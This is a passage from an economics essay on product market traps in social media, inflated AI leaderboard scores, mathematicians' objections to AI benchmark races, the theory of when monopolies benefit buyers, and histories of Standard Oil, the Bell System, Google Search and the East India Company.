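The harms described so far come from people misjudging a product or struggling to put it down. But buyers can understand a product, choose it freely and still be worse off because it exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), found evidence of this in social media. They describe their experiment more fully in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

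Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later pick amounts at random and make real offers to people whose answers suggested they would accept. To quit alone, TikTok users wanted an average of $55 and Instagram users $47. When the researchers said they would ask other participants on campus to quit as well, the averages fell to $39 and $37, since an app is worth less when fewer friends are on it.

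The researchers then asked students to suppose that every participant at their university, themselves included, would quit the app for a month. The average user was now willing to pay $24 for everyone to quit TikTok and $6 for everyone to quit Instagram. Including students who did not use the apps raised the averages to $43 and $9.

The two sets of answers are consistent. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at minus $24 with the app, because she would pay that much to make it disappear for everyone. Quitting alone would cost her another $55, because she would miss what her friends were sharing, and would leave her at minus $79. She keeps using TikTok because minus $24 is better than minus $79, a situation Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap. A standard measure of consumer surplus treats other people's use as fixed, so it would show her as $55 better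 off with the app.

Users' answers varied widely around the average. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it when the researchers asked directly. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The two measures were strongly correlated across people, but the measured size of the trap clearly depends on the question. College students may also fear missing out more than older people do. Some of the researchers have founded Nomo, a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

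I would take the existence of the trap more seriously than the exact prices.

Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would by itself solve the problem. They point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, and a new rival could do the same. For instance, people without accounts can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X.

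Whether AI creates a similar trap depends on what people use it for. The experiment included a maps app for comparison, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without it. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is much more like using a map than like joining Instagram, because it doesn't leave people who don't ask worse off. Companion apps don't fit the pattern of the trap well either, since the conversations are private.

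The closer parallel is competition among users. Suppose 100 people apply for one job and all of them use AI to improve their letters. Each has good reason to, because an unimproved letter would look worse than the others. But there is still only one job, so the applicants have spent time and money and their average chance of getting it is the same. Students whose marks depend on their class rank could face the same pressure. By contrast, when AI helps someone write working software or find a treatment, other people benefit even if her rivals use AI too.

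This matters for the survey estimates of what buyers gain from AI, because they rest on the kind of question that produced the $55 figure for TikTok. The answers don't show how many people would pay for their whole class or profession to give up AI together. Most uses of AI don't look like traps to me, but someone could find out by asking chatbot users the experiment's last question.

### Public scores

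Public scores matter because they reach people who have never tried a product, including investors and journalists. On LMArena, a well-known leaderboard, visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and their votes determine the ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

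Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if nothing has improved. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions and chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. The highest score will then be about 20 points above the true level on average, while a rival that submits one version gets no such advantage. New votes after the release can correct for luck, but not for a company tuning a version to please voters, which is the same problem GPT-4o had. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena score from an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and that people could not download. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They also disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer.

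Business buyers can ignore inflated scores and test models themselves. An insurer, for example, can run several models on a thousand old claims that its staff have already settled, then buy the one that makes the fewest costly mistakes. If enough customers do this, a score that doesn't reflect real performance won't earn a developer much for long. But the test needs staff who know the right answers, and it covers only what matters to the insurer. A model could pass even if it saves the insurer money by wrongly rejecting claims from people who are unlikely to complain. Investors can't run this kind of test, because they are betting on models that don't exist yet.

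### Famous problems as benchmarks

Mathematicians have raised a similar objection to how AI companies use their field. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which appears in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they argue that the push to solve them as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

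Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because people could rarely do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists say that companies often rush to announce AI solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated what is new or credited earlier work. The company gets publicity at once, while other people have to explain the solution, so part of the work is an externality in the sense used earlier.

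The timing of the mathematicians' statement was tied to OpenAI's announcement, three days earlier, of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026)). Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before, but now described companies as racing to develop powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society". In June, Michael Harris, a professor at Columbia University, had argued that the labs were using mathematics to attract investment so that each would survive a "competition to the death" (The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026)).

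Several replies defend the results themselves. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but says that many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that end. He has had free access to OpenAI's models but has never taken payment from the company. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, and can do the same with machine proofs that a computer has checked. His employer competes in this race, but the point is sound, because a true theorem is useful to whoever needs it, whatever the company's reason for proving it.

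Mathematicians also sometimes reward the wrong thing. In the same pair of responses, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan notes that universities have long judged people by their lists of publications, and finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing what universities reward. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) says that nothing stops the profession from giving jobs and promotions to people who explain what an AI has proved. He expects funding for mathematics to rise and thinks someone may well build AI that teaches understanding, though he grants that solving famous problems is the companies' commercial priority for now.

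These replies show that the race for famous problems can produce valuable results, but not that it leads developers to choose the most valuable problems. An obscure result that would help engineers brings a developer much less publicity than solving a problem with a prize, and a clear explanation of an old proof brings almost none. Cowen's proposal would lead to more of these explanations, but universities would pay for them, and AI companies would have no more reason to produce them themselves.

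## Why economists and courts accept some monopolies

A company can chase attention or public scores even when it has many rivals. A monopolist can also raise its price to earn more without serving anyone better. Even so, economists defend some monopolies, and American law allows many of them.

The argument for accepting a monopoly assumes that people value what the monopolist supplies, and that competing firms were unwilling to supply it or could do so only at greater expense. It also assumes that the benefit outweighs what buyers lose from the higher price and from any drop in effort by a seller without competitors. The monopoly should end once others could supply the same thing, because buyers then get nothing in return for the higher price.

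People who accept all of this can still disagree about a particular monopoly. It is hard to know what competitors would have done, and supplying something "more cheaply" can mean making it at a lower cost or selling it at a lower price.

### Lower costs and higher prices

Williamson (1968), in *Economies as an Antitrust Defense*, examined mergers that cut costs but also remove competition. The US Supreme Court then would not accept lower costs as a defence of such a merger, and had suggested that the savings could count against the merger because they might hurt smaller rivals. Williamson thought judges could not avoid weighing the savings against the loss of competition.

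Suppose that the price of a product, in dollars, is 100 minus the number of units people buy in a year. Several firms can make it for $50 a unit, and competition keeps the price at $50, so they sell 50 units. Buyers would have paid between $50 and almost $100 for each unit, so they gain $25 a unit on average. Their total gain, called consumer surplus, is $1,250. The firms earn only a normal return, which is already included in the $50 cost.

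Now the firms merge, and the new monopolist cuts the cost to $40. Its most profitable price is $70, at which it sells 30 units and makes $900. Consumer surplus falls to $450. The total is $1,350, so society as a whole is $100 better off, although buyers are $800 worse off.

The extra $100 is a $300 saving minus a $200 loss. The seller saves $300 by making 30 units for $10 less each. But people buy 20 fewer units than before, and those units were worth $200 more in total to buyers than they cost to make. Buyers also pay $20 more for each of the 30 units they still get, but that $600 only moves from them to the seller.

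A price rise mostly transfers money from buyers to the seller, so a fairly small cut in costs can outweigh it. Williamson calculated that a 4% cut in costs is enough to offset a 20% price rise if each 1% rise in price reduces sales by 2%.

This result depends on treating a dollar as worth the same whoever gets it. Williamson acknowledged that giving even slightly more weight to buyers could reverse the verdict. In the example, the gain disappears if a dollar for the seller counts for less than about 89 cents for a buyer. Lawyers disagree in the same way about what antitrust law should protect. *The (False?) Choice* (2013) contrasts a "total welfare" standard, which counts the gains and losses of everyone in society, with a "purchaser welfare" standard, which treats any loss to buyers in the market as a harm. The merger passes the total welfare standard but fails the purchaser welfare standard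 badly, since the monopolist would choose to charge $50 again only if its costs fell to zero.

The saving may also not be real. Glick (2024) objected that businesses call any reduction in their own costs an efficiency, whether or not society benefits. If the monopolist had lowered its cost to $40 per unit by forcing its suppliers to accept $10 less, the $300 saving would be the suppliers' loss, and the total would fall to $1,050.

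Williamson himself pointed out that competitors often find the same savings later. If they had reached a cost of $40 on their own, the price would have fallen to $40 and buyers would have gained $1,800. The monopoly therefore produces a gain of $100 a year until competitors would have caught up, and a loss of $450 a year after that. At the 10% discount rate Williamson used, the merger is worthwhile only if competitors would have needed more than about 17 years to catch up.

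Slower improvement can also outweigh a merger's savings. Williamson also calculated that a 10% saving was not worth having if the merger cut yearly productivity growth from 3% to less than 2%. He doubted that a monopoly was a good way to get technical progress, partly because competing firms try different approaches.

### The patent bargain

A monopoly is much easier to defend when the product would not exist without it. Suppose nobody sells the product yet, and a company could invent it and then make it for $40 a unit. The company would charge $70 and make $900 a year, just like the merged firm. But buyers would be $450 a year better off, because they couldn't get the product before.

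The company may still not invent the product if others can copy it. Suppose inventing it costs $5,000. If imitators arrive at once, the price falls to $40 and the inventor never gets its money back. A patent is meant to solve this problem by having the government give the inventor an exclusive right for a limited time. In return, the inventor publishes how the invention works, so that anyone can use it once the patent expires. With a profit of $900 a year, the inventor recovers its $5,000 in under six years, ignoring interest. When the patent ends, competition brings the price down to $40, and the buyers' gain rises from $450 to $1,800 a year.

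If somebody would have invented the product anyway, the same patent costs buyers $1,350 a year until it expires and gives them nothing in return. A patent that lasts longer than the inventor needs has the same cost in its extra years. Governments can't know in advance which inventions need protection or for how long, so a patent system will protect some inventors too much and others too little.

Patents can also cover a cheaper way of making something that people already buy. The old producers can keep using the old method. If they still sell at $50, an inventor whose cost is $40 can charge only a little under $50, not $70, and earns about $500 a year. Buyers are no worse off than before, unlike buyers after a merger. The table shows each case, with the inventor's price rounded up to $50.

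| Situation | Price | Units sold | Buyers' gain | Seller's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms, cost $50 | $50 | 50 | $1,250 | $0 | $1,250 |
| Merger to monopoly, cost $40 | $70 | 30 | $450 | $900 | $1,350 |
| Patented process, cost $40, old rivals remain | $50 | 50 | $1,250 | $500 | $1,750 |
| New product under patent, cost $40 | $70 | 30 | $450 | $900 | $1,350 |

A company can sometimes extend its patent protection by acquiring the rights to the next improvement. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, Judge Hand (1945) described how Alcoa held a patent on the first practical process for making aluminium. When that patent expired in 1906, anyone could use the process. But Alcoa also had an exclusive licence to a cheaper method under a second patent, so nobody could really compete with it until 1909.

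### Whether monopoly profit pays for innovation

The economist Joseph Schumpeter applied similar reasoning to capitalism as a whole in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought it was a mistake to judge a business at a single moment, because the most important feature of capitalism is the process by which new products and methods destroy old ones. In the passage reproduced in *Creative Destruction*, he argued that a system that always makes full use of its possibilities may do worse in the long run than one that never does, because the waste at each moment may be necessary for faster progress. In the patent example, buyers go without 30 units a year that they value at more than the cost of making them, but the product might not exist at all without that loss.

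On this view, monopoly profit does little lasting harm because it is temporary. It attracts imitators, and eventually someone makes the firm's product obsolete. Nordhaus's low estimate of the share innovators keep of the value they create is consistent with this view, at least for the economy as a whole.

Schumpeter's argument supports letting innovators become monopolists for a while, but it gives less reason to expect an established monopolist to keep innovating. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) showed that a secure monopolist has less to gain than a competitive firm from a cheaper production process, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already had.

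The same demand curve shows why. A monopolist with a cost of $50 per unit would charge $75 and make $625 a year. If a new process cut its cost to $40, it would make $900, so the process is worth $275 a year to it. A firm in a competitive market starts with no extra profit. If it patents the same process, it makes about $500 a year by slightly undercutting everyone else. If the research costs the equivalent of $400 a year, only the competitive firm will do it.

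Arrow's monopolist faces no threat from rivals, and the result changes when a rival might make the discovery first. A rival with a cost of $40 could take the whole market by charging just under $50, and the monopolist would lose its $625 profit. If the monopolist gets the process first, it makes $900. Winning is therefore worth $900 a year to the monopolist but only $500 to the rival. A monopolist that feels threatened may spend heavily on research, though partly to keep competitors out.

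New products can be another exception. *Product Innovation Incentives* models a firm that invents a substitute for an existing product. A monopolist selling both products can set their prices together, whereas a newcomer has to compete with whoever sells the old one. In the model, the monopolist has a stronger incentive than the newcomer to invent the new product if it is higher quality than the old one, and a weaker incentive otherwise.

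Theory alone therefore doesn't settle how much competition is best for innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, treating thin margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation was highest at an intermediate level of competition, so a graph of the relationship looks like an upside-down U.

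Their explanation is that competition motivates evenly matched firms but discourages those far behind. When two firms have equally good technology, competition leaves both with thin profits, and each can escape by getting ahead. A firm that is far behind has less reason to try to catch up if competition would take away most of what it could earn by doing so. Very strong competition also leaves fewer industries with evenly matched firms, so the discouraging effect starts to dominate.

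Innovation can also change the amount of competition, as when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead, in a much smaller sample, the curve had the same shape but the result was not statistically significant. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, a later review by Griffith and Van Reenen, gives the inverted U a central place.

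The curve peaked at a margin of about 5% of sales, close to the median in the data and far below monopoly levels. The finding supports letting successful firms earn more than the bare minimum, but it gives little support for letting one company have a market to itself. If it applies to AI, competition should encourage research most when the leading developers are close to one another in capability.

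### How American courts draw the line

American judges usually decide whether a monopoly is lawful by asking how the company got its position and how it keeps it, not by adding up gains and losses. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopoly, makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market, and courts have long distinguished monopolizing from merely having a monopoly.

Hand's opinion in the Alcoa case contains the best-known defence of companies that succeed by outcompeting their rivals. He wrote that a single producer may survive a contest "merely by virtue of his superior skill, foresight and industry", and that a competitor encouraged by law to compete "must not be turned upon when he wins". He still ruled against Alcoa, which made more than 90% of the new aluminium available in the United States. The company had kept building capacity before anyone else could enter,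 and its production grew almost eightfold between 1912 and 1934. Hand considered this an effective way to exclude rivals, even if Alcoa had done nothing dishonest after 1912.

Alcoa pointed out that its profits had averaged only about 10% on its capital. Hand replied that this was no excuse, because a company could make a fair profit and still charge more than it would under competition. He also thought Congress had wanted to preserve an economy of smaller firms for its own sake, even at some cost.

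That reasoning is hard on a company that grows by meeting demand. In 1966 the Supreme Court gave a clearer test in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* A company breaks the law if it has monopoly power in a market and wilfully acquired or maintained that power, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell easily failed this test, because its alarm companies had 87% of the market for approved services that monitored customers' buildings from a central station, and they had agreed to divide up territories, bought dozens of competitors and cut prices where rivals appeared.

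In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court went further and praised monopoly profits much as Schumpeter had. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least briefly, "induces risk taking that produces innovation and economic growth". Having a monopoly is therefore lawful unless the company also behaves anticompetitively. The case was about whether Verizon, a telephone company, had given rivals enough help in using its network, and the court held that antitrust law did not require any.

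In *“Dynamic Competition” Does Not Excuse Monopolization*, Baker (2008) quotes Scalia's passage to challenge the use of innovation as an excuse for monopolization. The usual objection is that the next innovation may well come from a company the monopolist has shut out. Scalia's argument is strongest for profits a company earns from its own invention, and much weaker for profits from blocking somebody else's.

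The court applied *Trinko* again in 2009 in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, also on FindLaw, and said that charging monopoly prices is not in itself illegal. It also repeated the test for predatory pricing, which would cover the earlier example of selling subscriptions at a loss until rivals give up. A plaintiff must show that the company sold below cost and had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses. A low price alone is not enough, because judges don't want to discourage companies from cutting prices.

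These rules can lead to a different conclusion from Williamson's. A company that wins with a better product may lawfully charge a price that makes buyers much worse off than they would be under competition, while one that excludes its rivals can break the law even if its costs are lower than theirs. Judges can examine what a company did, but they can only guess what prices and inventions would have existed without that conduct.

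### What the tolerance depends on

In every example where a monopoly benefits buyers, the monopolist earns its profit by selling to them. The inventor with a patent makes $900 only by supplying 30 units, which also gives buyers a gain of $450. If the invention were worth more to the inventor as a secret tool, the inventor could keep it, and buyers would gain nothing.

Antitrust law does little to prevent that. The *linkLine* opinion repeats the rule that businesses may choose whom they deal with, with limited exceptions. Courts have been able to leave monopolists this freedom because a company that refuses to sell normally loses money. The company's need for customers is therefore the public's main protection, and that protection would weaken if the company could earn more, or gain more power, without them.

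The state must also be able to end the arrangement. A patent expires on a fixed date, but a monopoly based on a better product does not, so if the company starts excluding rivals, somebody has to prove it in court. In *Grinnell*, the Supreme Court said that judges should then break up the monopoly's power or make it ineffective, and it upheld an order for Grinnell to give up its alarm companies. Williamson warned that a breakup can still make people worse off if the smaller companies have much higher costs.

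Court cases can also take years, and a company could do a great deal with its market position in that time. The government filed its complaint against Alcoa in April 1937, the trial produced more than 40,000 pages of testimony, and Hand ruled in March 1945, almost eight years after the complaint.

Williamson left the political effects of great private wealth out of his calculations. He thought they were serious but needed a separate judgement, ideally by Congress, and he mentioned a proposal to stop the 50 or 100 largest companies from growing by merger. Such a law would work only if Congress were willing to pass it and companies had to obey it. If a company became powerful enough to ignore a court, or so important to the government that officials would not challenge it, the public could not end its monopoly even after the benefits had stopped.

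## Four monopolies and what the public got from them

Standard Oil, the Bell System and Google each came to dominate a market that almost every American used, and the government eventually took all three to court. The East India Company, which had a monopoly on England's trade with Asia, went further and came to rule Bengal. All four supplied something people wanted, but they differed in who could still restrain them once they could earn more by serving people badly.

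### Standard Oil and the price of light

In the late nineteenth century most American homes burned kerosene for light, and Standard Oil refined most of it. Lamoreaux (2019) reports in *The Problem of Bigness* that the company's share of the US petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s. Over the same decade the price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10, much faster than prices in general. The price then stayed roughly level in real terms into the twentieth century.

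People put up with Standard Oil mainly because it gave them cheap light. By the 1890s many American economists thought that a "trust", then the term for a large combination of firms, could benefit consumers, and Standard Oil was one of their best examples. There was also no federal law against monopoly until 1890.

But a price that falls while a company grows may be falling for other reasons. Crude oil became cheaper as drillers opened new fields, and people at the time gave the fields most of the credit for lower prices. The margin between crude and refined oil prices is a better measure of what refiners did. The journalist Ida Tarbell tracked it in her 1904 history of the company. In the chapter reproduced in Observatory's *The Price of Oil*, the margin falls from 35 cents a gallon in 1866 to between 15 and 20 cents in 1870, when Standard was still one refiner among many. Lamoreaux reports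 that it again fell by about half during the 1870s. Most of the efficiency gains that historians credit to Standard came later, when the margin was no longer falling, so the company seems to have kept much of what it saved.

Standard Oil's rise owed a lot to the railways. Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* describes rebates on Standard's own shipments from 1868 and, in some later years, "drawbacks" on oil that its competitors shipped. Suppose a railway's public rate is $1 a barrel and Standard gets a 40-cent rebate. Standard then pays 60 cents a barrel while its rivals pay $1. With a drawback, the railway also gives Standard 40 cents of the $1 that a rival pays for each barrel.

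Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, explain why a railway would agree to this. The railways wanted to stop undercutting one another, but each could gain by cheating. Standard shipped so much oil that it could shift its business between lines until each had its agreed share, and the railways rewarded it for policing their cartel. An early version of the plan, the South Improvement Company, collapsed in 1872 because oil producers fiercely resisted it. For several months before the collapse, refiners outside the scheme faced ruin, and John D. Rockefeller, Standard's president, used that time to buy out most of his competitors in Cleveland.

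Priest (2012) disputes this account in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, though Lamoreaux thinks Priest's evidence is consistent with it. Other historians see the rebates as a fair discount for a customer that was cheaper to serve. That could justify a lower rate on Standard's own oil, but it is much harder to see how it could justify paying Standard on other companies' oil.

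McGee's investigation in *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958) led him to doubt the common belief that Standard ruined its rivals by selling below cost. A company with 90% of sales loses nine times as much in a price war as all its rivals combined, so buying them is usually cheaper, and Standard bought more than a hundred refiners. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* relies on McGee's work to defend the company.

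But Standard did charge far more where it had no rivals. Fetter's *The Standard Oil Trust Continued* reprints a report that gives prices for December 1904, after deducting freight. Oil from the same refinery near San Francisco sold for 7.2 cents a gallon in southern California, where several independent refiners operated, and for 15.7 cents in Washington state. The gap was 8.5 cents a gallon, when according to the report about 0.7 cents could be the difference between a 10% return and no profit. So even if McGee is right about predatory pricing, buyers in Washington may have paid twice as much as they needed to.

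The company also spent money on politics. Lamoreaux records that it gave $250,000 to the fund against William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. When Ohio's attorney general sued to dissolve the company, a Republican party boss wrote to warn him about his political future. The attorney general continued the suit and won in 1892, but Standard kept its monopoly by reorganising in New Jersey.

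The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, a lower court ordered the company's dissolution in 1909, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed in 1911, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. By then competitors with oil from newer fields had already reduced Standard's share of refining to about two thirds. Lamoreaux points out that the chief justice based the ruling on how Standard had excluded its competitors and made no attempt to measure harm to consumers.

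### The Bell System, its laboratory and its break-up

In its early years, the telephone spread fastest when Bell had competition. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business. The number of American telephones grew from fewer than 300,000 to about 6 million by 1907, and the independents ran nearly half of them. But competing networks often did not connect, so a shopkeeper might need two telephones to take calls from all customers. AT&T, Bell's parent company, argued that a single system under public regulation would serve people better, while buying many of its rivals.

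In the 1913 settlement known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies without official approval, and to let independents use its long-distance lines. In return, the government left the rest of the system intact. State and federal regulators went on to supervise AT&T's prices, and the bargain gave the public wider access to telephones and cheaper calls. The share of homes with a telephone rose from about 35% in 1920 to about 90% in 1970. A three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost $20.70 in 1915 and less than $2 in 1970, despite half a century of inflation.

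Telephone customers also paid for Bell Laboratories, whose work includes the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. The laboratory is the best historical example of monopoly profit paying for research, but it also shows a weakness of that arrangement. The Bell engineer Clarence Hickman built an answering machine in 1934, and AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought people might use the telephone less if they feared being recorded (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*). Regulators who could stop Bell from overcharging for a call could not require it to sell a product that nobody outside the company knew about.

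The government sued Bell in 1949 for shutting other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market. The 1956 decree that settled the case required Bell to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies, to separate the decree's effect from general growth in technology. They found that the decree led to a lasting increase in inventions based on Bell's patents. In a working paper with the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) had put the increase at 17% and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

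All of the lasting gain was outside telecommunications, probably because a free patent helps only a company that can reach customers. A start-up could use Bell's transistor patents to make a hearing aid and sell it to anyone. But nearly all the possible buyers of a telephone switch were Bell's own local companies, which bought from Bell's factory.

That was still true in 1974, when the government sued again. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, Bell then had more than 85% of local service, about 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the telephone equipment market. It employed a million people. The Justice Department accused Bell of using its local networks, which competitors needed to reach customers, to keep them out of the long-distance and equipment markets. AT&T settled in January 1982, and two years later it gave up its local companies, which became seven independent "Baby Bells".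 Within four years of the settlement, the share of equipment these local companies bought from Bell's old factory had fallen from 92% to 58%.

People worried that the break-up would destroy Bell Laboratories. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer picked out 232 narrow groups of technologies in which Bell had received at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit. They compared these with 6,144 other groups in the same broader fields, where Bell had patented little or nothing. Patenting in the two sets followed much the same path until 1982 and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than expected from the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

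The increase came from other companies. To estimate what Bell would have done without the break-up, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighting them to closely match Bell's record before 1982. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop of 24% from Bell's earlier average. But in a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more a year of the patents that later inventors cited most, an increase of 37%. Nearly two thirds of the overall rise came from firms that already held patents, so the United States had many capable inventors who had lacked a way into the market.

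Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies facing new competition may patent inventions they would once have kept secret. But research spending also rose, from about 4% to about 6% of sales among telecommunications companies outside Bell. A more serious problem is that cheap microchips might have caused a telecommunications boom in the 1980s anyway. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase when they used foreign telephone companies' patents to decide which technologies counted. This makes it less likely that Bell had simply chosen unusually promising fields, but it doesn't rule out an industry-wide boom.

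They also studied the break-up of Standard Oil and found that patenting in oil technologies rose by about 15%. I'd give this less weight.

Car ownership was growing quickly at the time, which gave people another reason to invent oil technologies. Because the early records are poor, the study also had to identify these technologies from 1930s patents, which may have favoured fields that had grown in the meantime. The Bell study is more convincing, and it makes it hard to argue that the country had to keep the monopoly to keep the research.

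### Google Search

In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) strongly criticizes Google but agrees that it won its users fairly. In the late 1990s people could choose among many search engines, and they moved to Google because its results were better. They paid nothing, since advertisers covered the cost.

The benefit to users appears to have been very large. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) estimated that the median American would have wanted about $17,500 to give up all search engines for a year. Like the survey on AI tools described earlier, this estimate covers the whole category, not one company's product.

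The legal case was about what Google did after it had come to dominate search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Google argued that it was paying for promotion and that people used it because it was the best. But according to Mehta's opinion, Google itself had estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's devices if it were no longer the default there. If people were choosing Google for its quality, most of them would switch back.

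Mehta found that Google could raise the price of its text ads without losing much business. He also cited a 2020 internal study that found the company would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. This suggests that by 2020 competition was no longer what kept the quality of results up. It doesn't show that Google made them worse, and the company kept spending heavily on search.

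The government asked for strong remedies, including a sale of Google's Chrome browser and a ban on payments for default status. In September 2025 Mehta rejected both, but he prohibited exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Vaheesan, whose institute filed briefs supporting the government, attributes the decision on payments to the harm a ban would do to the companies receiving them and to the prospect that AI would make Google's monopoly less secure.

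Generative AI barely featured in the original complaint from 2020. By the remedies hearings, millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and investors were putting huge sums into chatbot companies. Mehta thought these companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search engine had been for many years, so he saw less need for drastic measures. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's chatbot, Gemini, so that Google could not repeat its strategy in the new market.

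This was a bet on competition, which Google might also win. It is one of the leading AI developers and can still pay for prominent positions on other companies' devices as long as the contracts aren't exclusive. State officials have objected on appeal that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

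Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the 2024 ruling but reverse the decision to allow payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the whole ruling overturned, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the trial court about what the 2025 order requires. In a separate case about advertising technology, another judge found that Google had broken the law but declined in September 2026 to break up the company.

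### The East India Company in Bengal

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, the East India Company, the sole English right to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The monopoly was reasonable because the trade was so risky. A voyage to Asia and back took more than a year, many ships were lost, and the merchants had to pay for forts and face armed Portuguese and Dutch rivals. Few people would have taken such risks if any latecomer could then use the same ports. Even Adam Smith, who strongly disliked the Company, compared a temporary monopoly for merchants who open a dangerous new trade to an inventor's patent, and thought it should expire as a patent does.

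British buyers got pepper, Indian cotton and later tea from the Company. Legal tea was expensive, partly because the government taxed it heavily, and smugglers supplied much of what people drank. In 1784 Parliament cut the tax from 119% to 12.5%, and the Company's tea sales more than doubled within about two years. Until then, competition from smugglers had probably limited the Company's prices more than any law had.

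In India, stronger states kept the Company in check. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s and lost, and in 1690 had to pay a fine and ask the emperor for forgiveness. For decades afterwards it was mainly a trader, paying for Indian cloth largely with silver from Europe.

That changed within about eight years. The empire had weakened, and the Company had built up its army to fight the French. In 1757 one of its officers, Robert Clive, conspired with powerful people at the court of Bengal's ruler and defeated him at the Battle of Plassey. After the Company won another victory in 1764, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive told the directors in London to expect about £1.65 million a year after expenses.

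The Company could now buy its goods with tax money. If a weaver paid 10 rupees in tax and the Company then spent those 10 rupees on his cloth, he only got his own money back, while the Company got cloth it could sell in London. Customers there still paid willingly, but suppliers had lost much of their power to refuse a bad bargain. William Bolts wrote in *Considerations on India Affairs* (1772) that the Company's agents forced weavers to accept prices 15% to 40% below those in the open market. Bolts had fallen out with the Company and had reasons to attack it, but other witnesses also described coercion.

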